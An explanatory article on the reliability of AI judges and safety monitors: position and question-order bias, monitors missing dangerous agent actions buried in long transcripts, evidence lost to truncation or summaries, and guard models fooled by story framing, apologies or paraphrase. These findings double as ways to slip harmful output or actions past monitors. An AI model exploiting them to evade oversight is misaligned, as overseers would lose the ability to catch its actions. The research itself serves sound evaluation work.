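The judge picked the same reply in both orders in 75 of the 100 pairs. In the other 25, it picked the same position both times, choosing the first in 22 pairs and the second in 3. If it were wavering randomly between close replies, those two counts would be about equal, so the split shows a preference for the first position. Overall, the judge picked the first reply in 119 of its 200 verdicts, or 59.5%. The excess over 50% is half the difference between the two inconsistent shares, or (22% − 3%)/2 = 9.5 percentage points.

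*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) sorted real verdicts this way. Three judges compared pairs of summaries in both orders and could declare a tie.

| Judge | Inconsistent pairs | First place both times | Second place both times | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

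Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always favoured the second summary when its verdicts conflicted. On MT-Bench, however, Norman and colleagues measured a position bias of 0.041 for the same model, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 0.5 means that one position always wins. The tasks and prompts both differed, so either could explain the gap. Developers therefore have to measure a judge's position bias on their own task and prompt rather than rely on a published figure.

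Across the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench, the bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B also agreed with itself most often on repeat runs, scoring 0.992 out of 1, so repeat runs alone would not have revealed its bias. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning in the models that had it, so those models may behave differently in normal use.

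Some of the reported bias may come from ties. In the invented example, the bias cannot exceed half the flip rate, because each inconsistent pair adds at most one extra win for a position. But Llama 3.3 70B's reported bias of 0.057 is more than half its flip rate of 0.077. If the calculation counted ties as verdicts, a judge that favoured neither position but called 11% of pairs ties would pick the first reply less than half the time and so appear biased. Using different samples for the two measurements could also explain the mismatch.

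Among the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for consistency, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder problems with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% on MT-Bench to 38.0% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench. These rates include the noise floor, so position accounts for only part of them.

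Weaker judges are usually more sensitive to position. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports flip rates on LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 deliberately misleading comparisons. The rate was 32.0% for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 11.7% to 14.7% for four MiniMax models. Across eight judges, accuracy and flip rate had a correlation of −0.957, though this is only one dataset. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of 1,120 pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. A judge that chose at random between "first", "second" and "tie" would be inconsistent on only about 67% of pairs, so position must have strongly influenced the Llama verdicts.

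### What a tie can hide

A common remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie whenever the verdicts conflict. This prevents position from deciding the winner, but it discards information. In the invented example, the 22 pairs where the judge favoured whichever answer came first and the 3 where it favoured whichever came second would all become ties, hiding the direction of the bias. Those ties would also look the same as pairs the judge called equal in both orders.

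The judge may even have had a clear preference. Suppose it picks A with probability 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second. Its most likely verdicts are A in one order and B in the other, so the rule records a tie. Zhang and colleagues separate preference from position by using log-odds, L = ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of picking A. If position shifts the log-odds by the same amount in each order but in opposite directions, then

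preference for A = (L₁ + L₂)/2, and pull of first place = (L₁ − L₂)/2.

Here L₁ = 2.20 and L₂ = −0.41, which gives a preference of 0.90 and a pull of 1.30. The preference converts to a probability of about 71% that the judge would pick A if position had no effect. If the probabilities had been 0.9 and 0.1, the preference would have been zero. Both pairs count as ties under the usual rule.

This calculation needs probabilities, but many judges return only a label. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of position from many swapped pairs. They also show that a judge needs the option to declare a tie, because forcing it to choose between A and B hides how often it considers them equal.

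Artificial ties can also lead to contradictory verdicts. A judge may record A and B as a tie, and B and C as a tie, but rank A above C. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that ties were behind most contradictions of this general kind in its tests. Its method adds the probability of each outcome across the two orders and chooses the outcome with the largest total, instead of comparing final verdicts. In the earlier example, A would win by 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 to 0.7.

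With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, this reduced the share of five-answer sets containing a contradiction from 15.2% to 4.4% and raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.6%. Part of this gain in accuracy is automatic, because the method avoids many ties, and a tie counted as wrong whenever the reference answer named a winner. The gain still shows that breaking the ties did not make the verdicts worse overall.

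Most safety judges read one reply or transcript at a time, so there is no second reply to favour, but the order of any scores or criteria they choose from may still affect the verdict. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) ranked replies using scoring criteria in a fixed order, then compared the results with rankings that balanced the order. The top-ranked reply changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the lowest average bias, it changed on 21% to 38%. Small changes in score can reorder replies of similar quality, so these figures do not show how often a safe-or-unsafe verdict would flip.

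### Which question the judge answers first

A judge often has to answer more than one question about the same transcript, such as whether an action was harmful and whether it was deceptive. If it answers both in one conversation, its first answer can influence its second. The evidence closest to safety comes from Reiter and colleagues, who had seven models label tweets. On average, the models labelled tweets as hate speech 3.0 percentage points more often when the offensive-language label came first.

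Survey researchers have found that switching the order of two questions can change how people answer each one, but tends to leave the share who answer the two differently almost unchanged. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a 1997 Gallup poll in which 50% of people called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about Al Gore first. For Gore, the figure was 68% when people were asked about him first and 60% when they were asked about him second. The share who gave different answers about the two men was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other.

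The quantum question equality, or QQ equality, predicts this pattern. For two yes/no questions A and B, the chance of giving the same answer to both should not depend on their order:

p(A yes, then B yes) + p(A no, then B no) = p(B yes, then A yes) + p(B no, then A no).

Wang and Busemeyer (2013) derived the equality by applying the mathematics of quantum theory to human judgement. The theory does not require the brain to be a quantum computer. In its simplest version, a person's state of mind is an arrow on a flat surface, and each question has two axes at right angles, one for "yes" and one for "no". Answering a question moves the arrow onto the axis for that answer. The chance that the next answer matches is cos² of the angle between the two questions' "yes" axes. The order of the questions doesn't change that angle, so it doesn't change the chance of matching answers, although it can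 change the share of "yes" answers to each question.

In *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) tested the prediction on 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 participants each, and on two experiments of their own. According to Inside Science's *Quantum Math Could Explain Irrational Reasoning* (2014), the equality held whenever the two questions were asked back to back but failed, as the researchers had predicted, when a third question came between them.

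If the equality holds, any rise in "yes to A, no to B" must come with an equal fall in "no to A, yes to B". Busemeyer and Wang (2015), two of the researchers behind the test, report a correlation of −0.82 between these changes across the 70 surveys, where a perfect match would give −1. The correlation is stronger evidence than the number of surveys that passed, because a survey with no order effect satisfies the equality automatically.

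The result does not prove that human judgement follows quantum rules. Kang shows that a simpler process also satisfies the equality exactly. In this process, a respondent sometimes repeats the first answer and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. The 2014 study tested a version of this explanation on the human data and found that it fit poorly, but a language model could still behave that way.

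### Harmful and deceptive: an example

Suppose a judge reviews 100 transcripts. It calls 80% of the actions harmful when asked about harm first, and 40% deceptive when asked about deception first. On the second question, it repeats its first answer half the time and otherwise answers independently. The table shows the expected results.

| Answers | "Harmful?" first | "Deceptive?" first |
|---|---|---|
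| Harmful and deceptive | 56 | 36 |
| Harmful only | 24 | 24 |
| Deceptive only | 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 16 | 36 |
| **Total harmful** | **80** | **60** |
| **Total deceptive** | **60** | **40** |
| **Same answer to both** | **72** | **72** |

The QQ equality holds because the judge gives both questions the same answer on 72 transcripts in each order. But swapping the questions reduces the number of actions it calls harmful from 80 to 60. A judge can therefore satisfy the equality and still give very different verdicts when the order changes.

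The number of matching answers can depend on which question comes first. If the judge carries a "yes" over to the second question half the time but never carries over a "no", it gives matching answers on 68 transcripts when the harm question comes first and 48 when the deception question does. The gap of 20 transcripts suggests that one answer carries over more than the other, but it does not show which order gives the better verdicts.

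Comparing a judge's verdicts on each transcript in both orders is a more direct test of whether order matters than the QQ equality. When applied to a judge, the QQ equality is mainly useful as a clue to how the first answer affects the second.

### The 2026 audit and its certain answers

Kang's audit, published in July 2026, tested the equality on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model. It used 18 pairs of questions, most of them from old opinion surveys and none designed to test safety verdicts. Kang asked the first question and recorded the probability of each answer, then continued the conversation twice, once with "yes" filled in as the model's answer and once with "no", and recorded the probabilities for the second question. This gave the probability of every combination of answers without sampling noise.

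The model satisfied the equality to within 2 percentage points on 5 pairs and violated it on 13. The violations included all five pairs of new judgement questions with "Yes" and "No" as the answers. In each of those five pairs, moving at least one of the questions from first to second place shifted its probability of "yes" by 49 points or more.

These results are hard to interpret because the model was nearly certain of most answers. Kang calls a pair saturated if more than half of the recorded answers had a probability above 99%, and 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. A survey in which 70% of people answer "yes" contains a mixture of views, but a model that gives "yes" a 99.9% probability behaves like one person with a firm view. If every answer is certain, the chance of matching answers is either 0% or 100% in each order, so the equality either holds exactly or fails by the maximum amount.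 Many different processes could produce either result.

A pair of questions can satisfy the equality even when their order changes the model's answers. With one question of a pair first, the model answered "yes" to both with 38.7% probability and "no" to both otherwise. In the reverse order, it always answered "no" to both. The equality still held because the two answers matched each other every time.

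The answer labels also mattered. For 13 pairs, Kang labeled the answers A and B, then repeated the test with the labels' meanings swapped. This changed four results from a violation to a pass. In the Clinton–Gore pair, the difference between the two orders was −56 percentage points with one set of labels and +92 with the other, so the average of +18 is far from both. Asking the model to answer as a survey respondent still left 7 of the 8 pairs tested this way saturated.

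The audit is good evidence that question order can strongly affect this model, but weak evidence about why. Safety judges with low noise floors may be just as certain on single transcripts. Counting verdicts across many transcripts, as in the harm and deception example, gives a mixture of answers again, but violations in opposite directions can then cancel out.

### Which transcript the judge reads first

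An item can also affect the verdict on the next one in the same request, an effect called carry-over. The most relevant experiment again used tweets, not agent transcripts. Reiter and colleagues found that labelling tweets in batches of six lowered the share labelled offensive, but their result doesn't separate carry-over from the effects of a longer prompt and of having to give several answers.

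Carry-over from one item to the next could take at least two forms. The judge might repeat its previous verdict, or it might compare each item with the one before, so that deleting a backup folder seems minor after a transcript about building a weapon. Survey respondents show both patterns.

Even a weak tendency to repeat the previous verdict could matter. Suppose a judge would call a safe transcript unsafe 5% of the time when judging it alone, but repeats its previous verdict 10% of the time when judging several in a row. The chance of a false positive is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14.5% after an "unsafe" verdict and 4.5% after a "safe" one. If the transcripts are in random order, these changes cancel out on average, so the harmful-response rate stays the same. So if the tweets were in random order, repetition alone would not explain the fall in offensive labels.

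A direct test would keep one transcript fixed and change only the one before it. Kang's method could be adapted to separate the two forms of carry-over. The researcher would write "safe" or "unsafe" in the judge's turn after the first transcript, then measure the verdict on the second. Changing only the inserted verdict would test whether the earlier verdict affects the later one, and changing only the first transcript would test whether its content does.

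A batch of six transcripts has 720 possible orders, but six carefully chosen ones are enough to put every transcript in every position once and directly after each of the others once.

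## What happens when a transcript is long, cut or incomplete?

A judge can overlook a deleted backup folder for two reasons. The delete command may be among thousands of harmless commands in the text it receives, or software may have removed the command before the judge read anything. A better model or more reasoning can help with the first problem but not the second, because a judge that receives the same text for a safe run and an unsafe one can't tell them apart.

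*The Oversight Gap* (2026) shows both failures in agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. In one condition, the transcript contained no information about the correct verdict, and the monitors were right about half the time (49.6% to 50.3%) at every length. In another, monitors could work out the verdict by applying a given rule to a pair of transcripts. Two of the seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short sessions did not predict the drop.

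### Dangerous actions after 800,000 tokens

Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier benchmarks for monitors rarely included transcripts longer than 100,000. In May 2026, Martin and Roger, in *Classifier Context Rot*, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on transcripts that contained a dangerous action, first alone and then after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. The models missed the action 2 to 30 times more often in the long version. The action was just as dangerous in both versions, so the extra misses are monitor errors.

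The ratios do not show how many more actions each monitor missed. A doubling from 20% to 40% adds 20 percentage points to a monitor's miss rate, while a thirtyfold rise from 0.5% to 15% adds 14.5.

The monitors did worst when the action was in the middle. With 500,000 tokens before the relevant transcript and 100,000 after it, a model without extended reasoning detected only 5% of the actions. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also got worse, but by much less.

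Length also matters in far shorter texts. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) mixed harmful and harmless social media posts into lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens and asked three small open models to pick out the harmful ones. The models found a smaller share of the harmful posts as the lists grew. They generally did best on posts near the beginning, although they sometimes did as well on posts in the middle of longer lists. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) found that models also became less accurate with longer inputs on tasks unrelated to safety, even though the tasks were deliberately simple.

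Judges also miss evidence for reasons other than length. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash received the full transcript of each agent run, including every tool call, and the source code of the benchmark's own grader. The model still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the grader found. When the researchers added the server's audit logs, the model missed the same 12 and raised two more false alarms. The grader detects these violations with fixed rules that check the details of each tool call.

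### Reasoning, reminders and repeated checks

Martin and Roger tried several ways to help monitors with long transcripts. More reasoning usually helped, but Claude Opus 4.6 did not use its larger reasoning allowance, and GPT-5.4 gained nothing from extra reasoning when the harmless activity came first. Reminders after each tool call to look for malicious actions helped monitors find obvious ones, but not subtle ones with 300,000 tokens of other activity on each side.

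Another approach is to run the monitor at several points in the session, each time on everything up to that point. More frequent checks caught more actions, because each action was then more likely to be near the end of the text in one of the checks. With n evenly spaced checks, the monitor reads (n + 1)/2 times as much text as in a single check at the end, or 5.5 times as much for ten checks. Each check is also another chance for a false alarm. With a 1% false positive rate and independent checks, ten checks would flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of harmless sessions. The true figure would probably be lower, because the checks share most of their text.

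Martin and Roger adjusted each model's prompt until the model flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts, but they did not measure this rate precisely enough to settle how much these methods help. Comparisons of one model across transcript lengths are therefore more reliable than comparisons between models. A monitor constantly reminded to look for danger may also flag more of everything, including harmless work, which could account for some of its apparent improvement. All the dangerous actions in the study were brief, and Martin and Roger think that harm spread over many steps could be even harder to detect.

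Training did not solve the problem in general either. After training on examples like those in one of the two tests, GPT-4.1 improved greatly on that test but not significantly on the other.

Splitting the transcript is simpler, but the usual settings may leave the segments too long. With Inspect Scout's default limit of 80% of the context window, a segment for a model with a million-token window could contain 800,000 tokens, the same length as the harmless activity that made the monitors worse. Much shorter segments have other drawbacks. When Ghorbanpour and Fraser gave Llama 3 8B one post at a time, it found 89% of the hate speech in one dataset, but only 48% of the posts it flagged were hate speech. Short segments can also separate an action from the message that authorised it.

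### Two ways to cut the backup transcript

Suppose the backup deletion happens in two sessions that differ only in their first message. In one, the user says that the agent may delete anything in "backups", so the correct verdict is "safe"; without that permission, the correct verdict in the other is "unsafe". The table shows what happens to each piece of evidence when software shortens the transcripts.

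| Text that reaches the judge | Permission, if given | Deletion | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | Visible | Visible | The judge can get both verdicts right |
| Start removed | Missing | Visible | The sessions look identical, so the same verdict on both is wrong for one |
| End removed | Visible | Missing | The unsafe session looks harmless |
| Summary: "The agent found large folders and freed 180 GB" | Missing | Missing | Both sessions look harmless |

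If the software cuts the start of a transcript, a judge that sees no permission in the remaining text cannot tell whether the user never gave it or the software removed it. For some guard models, Jiang and colleagues kept the beginning and end and removed the middle. That would preserve the first message but could remove the deletion. All of these cuts change the transcript's content, so a flipped verdict may be the fault of the engineer who chose the cut rather than the judge.

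Some judges receive only part of the record. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), one safety judge received only the agent's latest step, or that step and up to two earlier ones, so it would not see a permission given at the start of a long session. The prompt in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) tells the judge to assess whether the agent stayed within its permitted scope. It includes the full trace but limits background context to 8,000 characters. It also tells the judge that an empty evidence log does not prove safety.

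Shorter inputs cost less and, as with Anthropic's monitor, can leave out text that an attacker may have written. *ScopeJudge* (2026) compares inputs ranging from the policy and the proposed action alone to the full transcript, including one in which a second copy of the model summarises each tool output. *ScopeBench* (2026) avoids a fixed cut by giving the judge tools to search the complete transcript and retrieve individual steps. To report a violation, the judge must cite the tool call and the rule it broke.

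### A judge that cannot see the fault

There is little direct evidence on how cuts and summaries change safety verdicts on agents, though *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) addresses a closely related question. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) ran a controlled test of missing steps in customer service. He wrote a script that handled simulated refund requests correctly, then made copies with one fault each, so every faulty run had a matching run without the fault. One judge, the small model Qwen 2.5 14B, saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply.

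For 200 of the 300 faults, the final reply was the same as in the clean run. For example, the agent might issue a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. The judge flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on their type, which looks like partial success. But it flagged their clean twins just as often, because it had received exactly the same text. Mohammadi measures this with

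paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean twins flagged.

Paired discrimination was zero for all four types. The judge was reacting to the kind of case. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds but none of 50 correct runs in which the agent had passed an ineligible request to a person. In a later test with newer software for running the model, the judge flagged only 20% to 26% of the same faults, and its paired discrimination was still zero.

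When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 clean runs. When it saw every step but was asked to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination was 0.69. Both the missing text and the question therefore affected its verdicts.

The step-by-step judge still made mistakes about evidence it could see. Some faulty runs ended with one of four invented claims, such as that the agent had cancelled a subscription. The judge flagged one of these claims every time but the other three only once in 42 runs. These figures come from one small model and one simulated support desk. The zero result, however, would apply to any judge that received only the request and an unchanged reply.

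Even a complete transcript can lack the evidence a judge needs. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared a judge that read the transcript with one that inspected the files, web pages and other data the agent left behind. Across 127 confirmed harms, the transcript judge caught 60%, the inspecting judge caught 78%, and at least one of them caught 86%. Both missed the harm in a case much like the backup deletion, where the inspecting judge could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. A third judge, given both the transcript and the data, caught it.

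That third judge did not do better overall. On one benchmark, it made about half as many tool calls as the inspecting judge (12.6 against 24.1 per run), and it missed more harms across the study. Setia and colleagues therefore recommend running two separate judges and flagging a run if either reports harm. This also increases false alarms. On 86 harmless runs, the transcript judge flagged 6 and the inspecting judge flagged 14, so the combined rule would flag between 14 and 20.

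### Replies that stop early

Earlier research had noticed that cutting single replies short affects results. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that the number of tokens a model could generate changed the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a model to produce harmful behaviour, by up to 30%. Previous papers had used different limits, so their results were not comparable. The figure applies to an older method that searched replies for set phrases, and it does not measure how much a language model's verdicts would change. *HarmBench* replaced that method with a trained classifier and fixed the length at 512 tokens.

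*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the field still has no standard response length. Some researchers fix how much the model writes, and others fix how much the judge reads. Beyer and colleagues recommend judging the whole reply, because that is what a user would normally see. They also point out that a model can begin by complying and then continue with a safe answer. Cutting such a reply early would leave only the compliant opening.

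A judge may well call a reply harmful even if it was cut off before any harmful details. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) tested replies that only promised a step-by-step guide. With one judge prompt, they received an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1, despite an explicit instruction to treat them as harmless. A cut can also lead a judge to call a harmful reply harmless, if it removes the harmful details.

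Newer tests suggest that the effect depends on the judge and the benchmark. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compared scores for 35 cut-off replies and 365 complete ones from an AI dental hygiene coach. All five judges gave the cut-off replies lower scores for following instructions, but GPT-6.1 Sol rated them slightly higher for completeness (0.807 against 0.781). These scores measure quality, not safety. The cut-off replies were also not shortened copies of the complete ones, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

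*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) estimates how much cut-off replies could affect a benchmark by multiplying the share of replies that were cut by the difference in pass rate between cut and complete replies. If 5% of replies were cut and their pass rate differed by 40 percentage points, the effect would be at most 2 points. Only one combination of model and test category exceeded the study's threshold, at 10 points, because a fault made the model produce endless accented characters. Cut-off replies may therefore matter little when the length limit is generous. The method does not compare verdicts on the same reply before and after a cut, so it cannot show how many verdicts would flip.

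### Warning the judge about gaps

An engineer who has to use an incomplete record could at least tell the judge that it is incomplete. Shah, Kakade and Patel tested this in November 2026 on a task outside safety (*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*). Four judges checked whether answers cited internet standards that newer ones had replaced. They received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, and in some conditions a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had removed half the replacements from that record, so it listed 24 outdated documents as "in force".

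The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught. It also shows false alarms on 48 correct answers, which cited documents that newer documents had updated but not replaced.

| Judge | Errors caught: no record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record and warning | False alarms: no record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
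| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Every judge caught fewer errors with the incomplete record than with no record. The judges made no comment on most of the answers they missed. Replacing "in force" in the record with "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not bring the catch rate back up. An omission was therefore enough to mislead the judges, even when the record contained no false statement.

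A warning that the record might omit replacements restored most of the catches for GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Claude also returned to its original level, with eight verdicts corrected and none made worse. The improvement was not significant after adjusting for twelve tests (p = 0.062), and neither was Gemma's smaller recovery.

The false alarms returned too, although the record was correct about the updated documents. A judge that weighed the record against the texts should have kept trusting it there. Shah and colleagues conclude that the warned judges seem to have gone back to relying on the texts alone. The judges also caught fewer errors when the researchers removed a second random half of the replacements. This brought the total to 36 distinct gaps, but the researchers tested the warning only on the first 24. All the gaps came from one collection of documents, and each judge answered once.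 Still, an engineer who adds such a warning to a safety monitor should count false alarms as well as recovered errors.

A warning would probably help less with a cut transcript. Shah's judges could work out the missing replacement because they still had both documents. If software has removed the backup deletion, a warning can't restore it, and a judge that must answer "safe" or "unsafe" can only guess. Setia and colleagues let their judges withhold a verdict when they had not seen the relevant evidence, and reported how often each judge did so. With that option, a missing deletion would lead to a request for the rest of the transcript instead of a "safe" verdict.

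## Do the tone and layout of a reply change its verdict?

A reply can present the same information as a list, a formal report or a story, with or without an apology. These differences should not change a judge's verdict if the policy's only criterion is whether the reply contains usable harmful detail. Most experiments on this have used single chat replies, not agent transcripts. Their results depend heavily on the judge and on how much of the text changes.

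### The same reply as a list, a report and a story

Eiras and colleagues had a model restyle their 100 replies. Human labels hardly changed, so the judges' error rates should have stayed the same. The table shows each judge's false negative rate, then its false positive rate.

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% / 22% | 14% / 16% | 24% / 20% | 36% / 14% |
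| ShieldGemma | 50% / 10% | 48% / 10% | 52% / 8% | 70% / 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% / 12% | 2% / 12% | 4% / 16% | 2% / 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% / 12% | 2% / 10% | 2% / 10% | 12% / 6% |

Each reply accounts for 2 percentage points, so bullet points made little difference. The story style had a much larger effect on the HarmBench classifier, which missed 6 of the 50 harmful replies in their original form and 18 as stories. The published totals do not show which verdicts changed, but the two extreme cases can be tested. If the classifier missed the same six replies again, twelve verdicts moved to "safe" and none moved back, and the McNemar test gives p = 0.0005. If it caught all six as stories, eighteen other verdicts moved to "safe", and p = 0.023. The rise is therefore unlikely to be chance, although the study tested twelve combinations of judge and style. WildGuard's rise from one missed reply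 to six is weaker evidence, because p = 0.06 even if five verdicts moved to "safe" and none moved back.

Three of the judges also flagged fewer safe replies when the replies were written as stories. For those judges, the story style seems to have hidden harm and also made "safe" verdicts more likely in general. Llama Guard 3 instead flagged three more safe replies.

The study did not test why stories had this effect. In its example, a list of ways to infiltrate a government agency becomes a story in which a stranger claims to have forgotten a password. The story still contains the method, but the judge has to extract it from the narrative, which may be harder for a classifier trained mainly on plain instructions.

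### Sentences that change only the tone

Most of the eight judges that Zhou and colleagues tested rarely changed their verdicts when a passage was added to an otherwise unchanged reply. The eight include a simple keyword matcher and count GPT-4o-mini twice, because it ran under two sets of instructions. Passages that changed only the tone flipped an average of 2.1% of the correct verdicts from GPT-4o-mini under its general instructions and 1.7% of those from Llama Guard 4, both several times the judge's noise floor. For every other language model judge, the average was 0.6% or less. Passages that also made a claim flipped more correct verdicts, up to 19.9% for GPT-4o-mini and 12.3% for Llama Guard 4.

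The reasoning model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b was the steadiest of the guard models. No passage of either kind flipped more than 1.2% of its correct verdicts, which is below its noise floor of 1.5%. GPT-4o-mini also became much steadier when told to grade only the content.

These flip rates do not count wrong verdicts that became right. When Zhou and colleagues added a moralising ending to 300 harmful replies, Llama Guard 4 flagged 16 that it had previously missed and still flagged all those it had caught before. The flip rate for that ending is 0%, yet the harmful-response rate rose by 5.3 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 likewise flagged ten more harmful replies when they opened with a disclaimer. The verdicts became more accurate only by accident, because the harmful text was the same in both versions. A developer comparing a model that moralises with one that does not would see a difference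 in harmful-response rates that came partly from the ending.

At least two differences could explain why these effects are small while the effect of stories is large. Rewriting a reply as a story changes every sentence, while adding a passage leaves the harmful text in its original words. The judges were also different. Zhou and colleagues did not test the HarmBench classifier, ShieldGemma or WildGuard, the three that missed more harm in stories. Running the same judges on both kinds of change would separate these explanations. Zhou and colleagues also left out the most capable general models, mainly because of cost and usage limits.

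### Apologies and longer wording

Judges that compare two replies can react much more strongly to tone. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) asked 11 judges which of two replies was safer, or whether they were equally safe. The replies answered 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity and other safety problems. The researchers added a fixed apology to some replies and had the model Command R make others longer without changing their meaning.

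The researchers ran two tests. In the first, the judge compared a reply with an altered copy of itself, so the right answer was always a tie. The score is the share of comparisons the altered copy won minus the share it lost. In the second, as in a normal evaluation, the judge compared replies from two models. They altered all of one model's replies and measured how much its win rate changed. The table gives both results in percentage points, and a positive number means the judge favoured the altered text.

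| Judge | Apology, against its own original | Longer wording, against its own original | Apology, between two models | Longer wording, between two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | −25 | 15 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | −14 | 13 | −1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | −9 | 12 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | −12 | 10 | −1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | −5 | 4 | 0 |
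| Mistral 8x7B | 40 | −22 | 5 | −2 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | −5 | 1 | −1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | 8 | −8 | −1 |

The apology had a much smaller effect when the judge compared replies from different models, because those replies usually differed in other ways too. When two replies are nearly identical, even a slight preference for apologies can decide the verdict. The smaller figures are therefore the better guide to real comparisons. Even so, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, a model that won half its comparisons would win about 65% if it began every reply with the apology. Repeat runs changed win rates by at most 0.6 points, so noise does not explain the shift.

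Lengthening the replies changed win rates by less than 2.5 points for every judge, although earlier studies found that judges prefer longer answers. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant note that the longer answers in those studies may also have contained more information, whereas in this experiment Command R only reworded the replies.

In the study's example, the apology changes the tone but also states that the model will not answer, which Zhou and colleagues would class as a claim. This may be one reason for its large effect. Apologies often accompany refusals, so a judge may have learned to treat an apology as a sign of safety. The usual check of agreement with human labels would not reveal this shortcut if most safe replies in the test set also contained apologies.

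Command R penalised the apology, so the judges do not share a single bias that one correction could remove. The order of the two replies had an even larger effect for some judges, moving win rates by up to 29 points, with Claude 3 Haiku favouring the second reply.

### Blank lines, extra spaces and indentation

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a RAND Corporation testing tool that can change a reply's layout without changing its wording, by adding or removing blank lines, inserting extra spaces and indenting lines. Dev, Sloan and colleagues tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, using replies from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and FORTRESS. They conclude that changes in layout reduce judges' reliability more than paraphrasing does.

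On HarmBench, the judges matched the expected label less often after the three layout changes (50% to 62% of replies) than after paraphrasing (72%). On FORTRESS, they matched it more often after the layout changes (73% to 83%) than after paraphrasing (58%).

These figures don't measure how often verdicts changed. A judge that mislabels a reply in its original form will probably mislabel it again after the layout changes, and the score counts this as a failure even though the verdict stayed the same. The test that repeated the original replies is a useful baseline. In that test, judges matched the expected label on 68% of replies on HarmBench and 83% on FORTRESS. Compared with this baseline, layout changes may have lowered the match rate by 6 to 18 points on HarmBench and 1 to 11 on FORTRESS.

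The samples are too small to confirm even those differences. The researchers report using ten items per test, but some of the HarmBench percentages would require at least fifteen. If a judge is right on 5 of 10 items, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 19% to 81%. Averaging four judges does not solve this, because all four read the same items.

The researchers also had GPT-4o mini make the layout changes and then reviewed the results. A short program could insert blank lines and guarantee that every word stayed the same. Indenting an agent's code could also change what it does if the code is in Python, a programming language where indentation determines which commands belong together.

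The researchers also used the harness to test changes that should alter the verdict. When they rewrote FORTRESS replies to reverse the correct label, the judges gave the new label only half the time on average. In this small sample, the judges' failure to catch real changes in content was a bigger problem than their sensitivity to spacing.

### Paraphrase and translation

Paraphrasing changes more of a reply than reformatting does, and it is harder to show that the meaning has stayed the same. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six guard models on paraphrased text. Of the replies that a guard had confidently rated unsafe, 36% to 75% had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe. Fewer than 1% of the replies it had confidently rated safe had a paraphrase that it rated unsafe.

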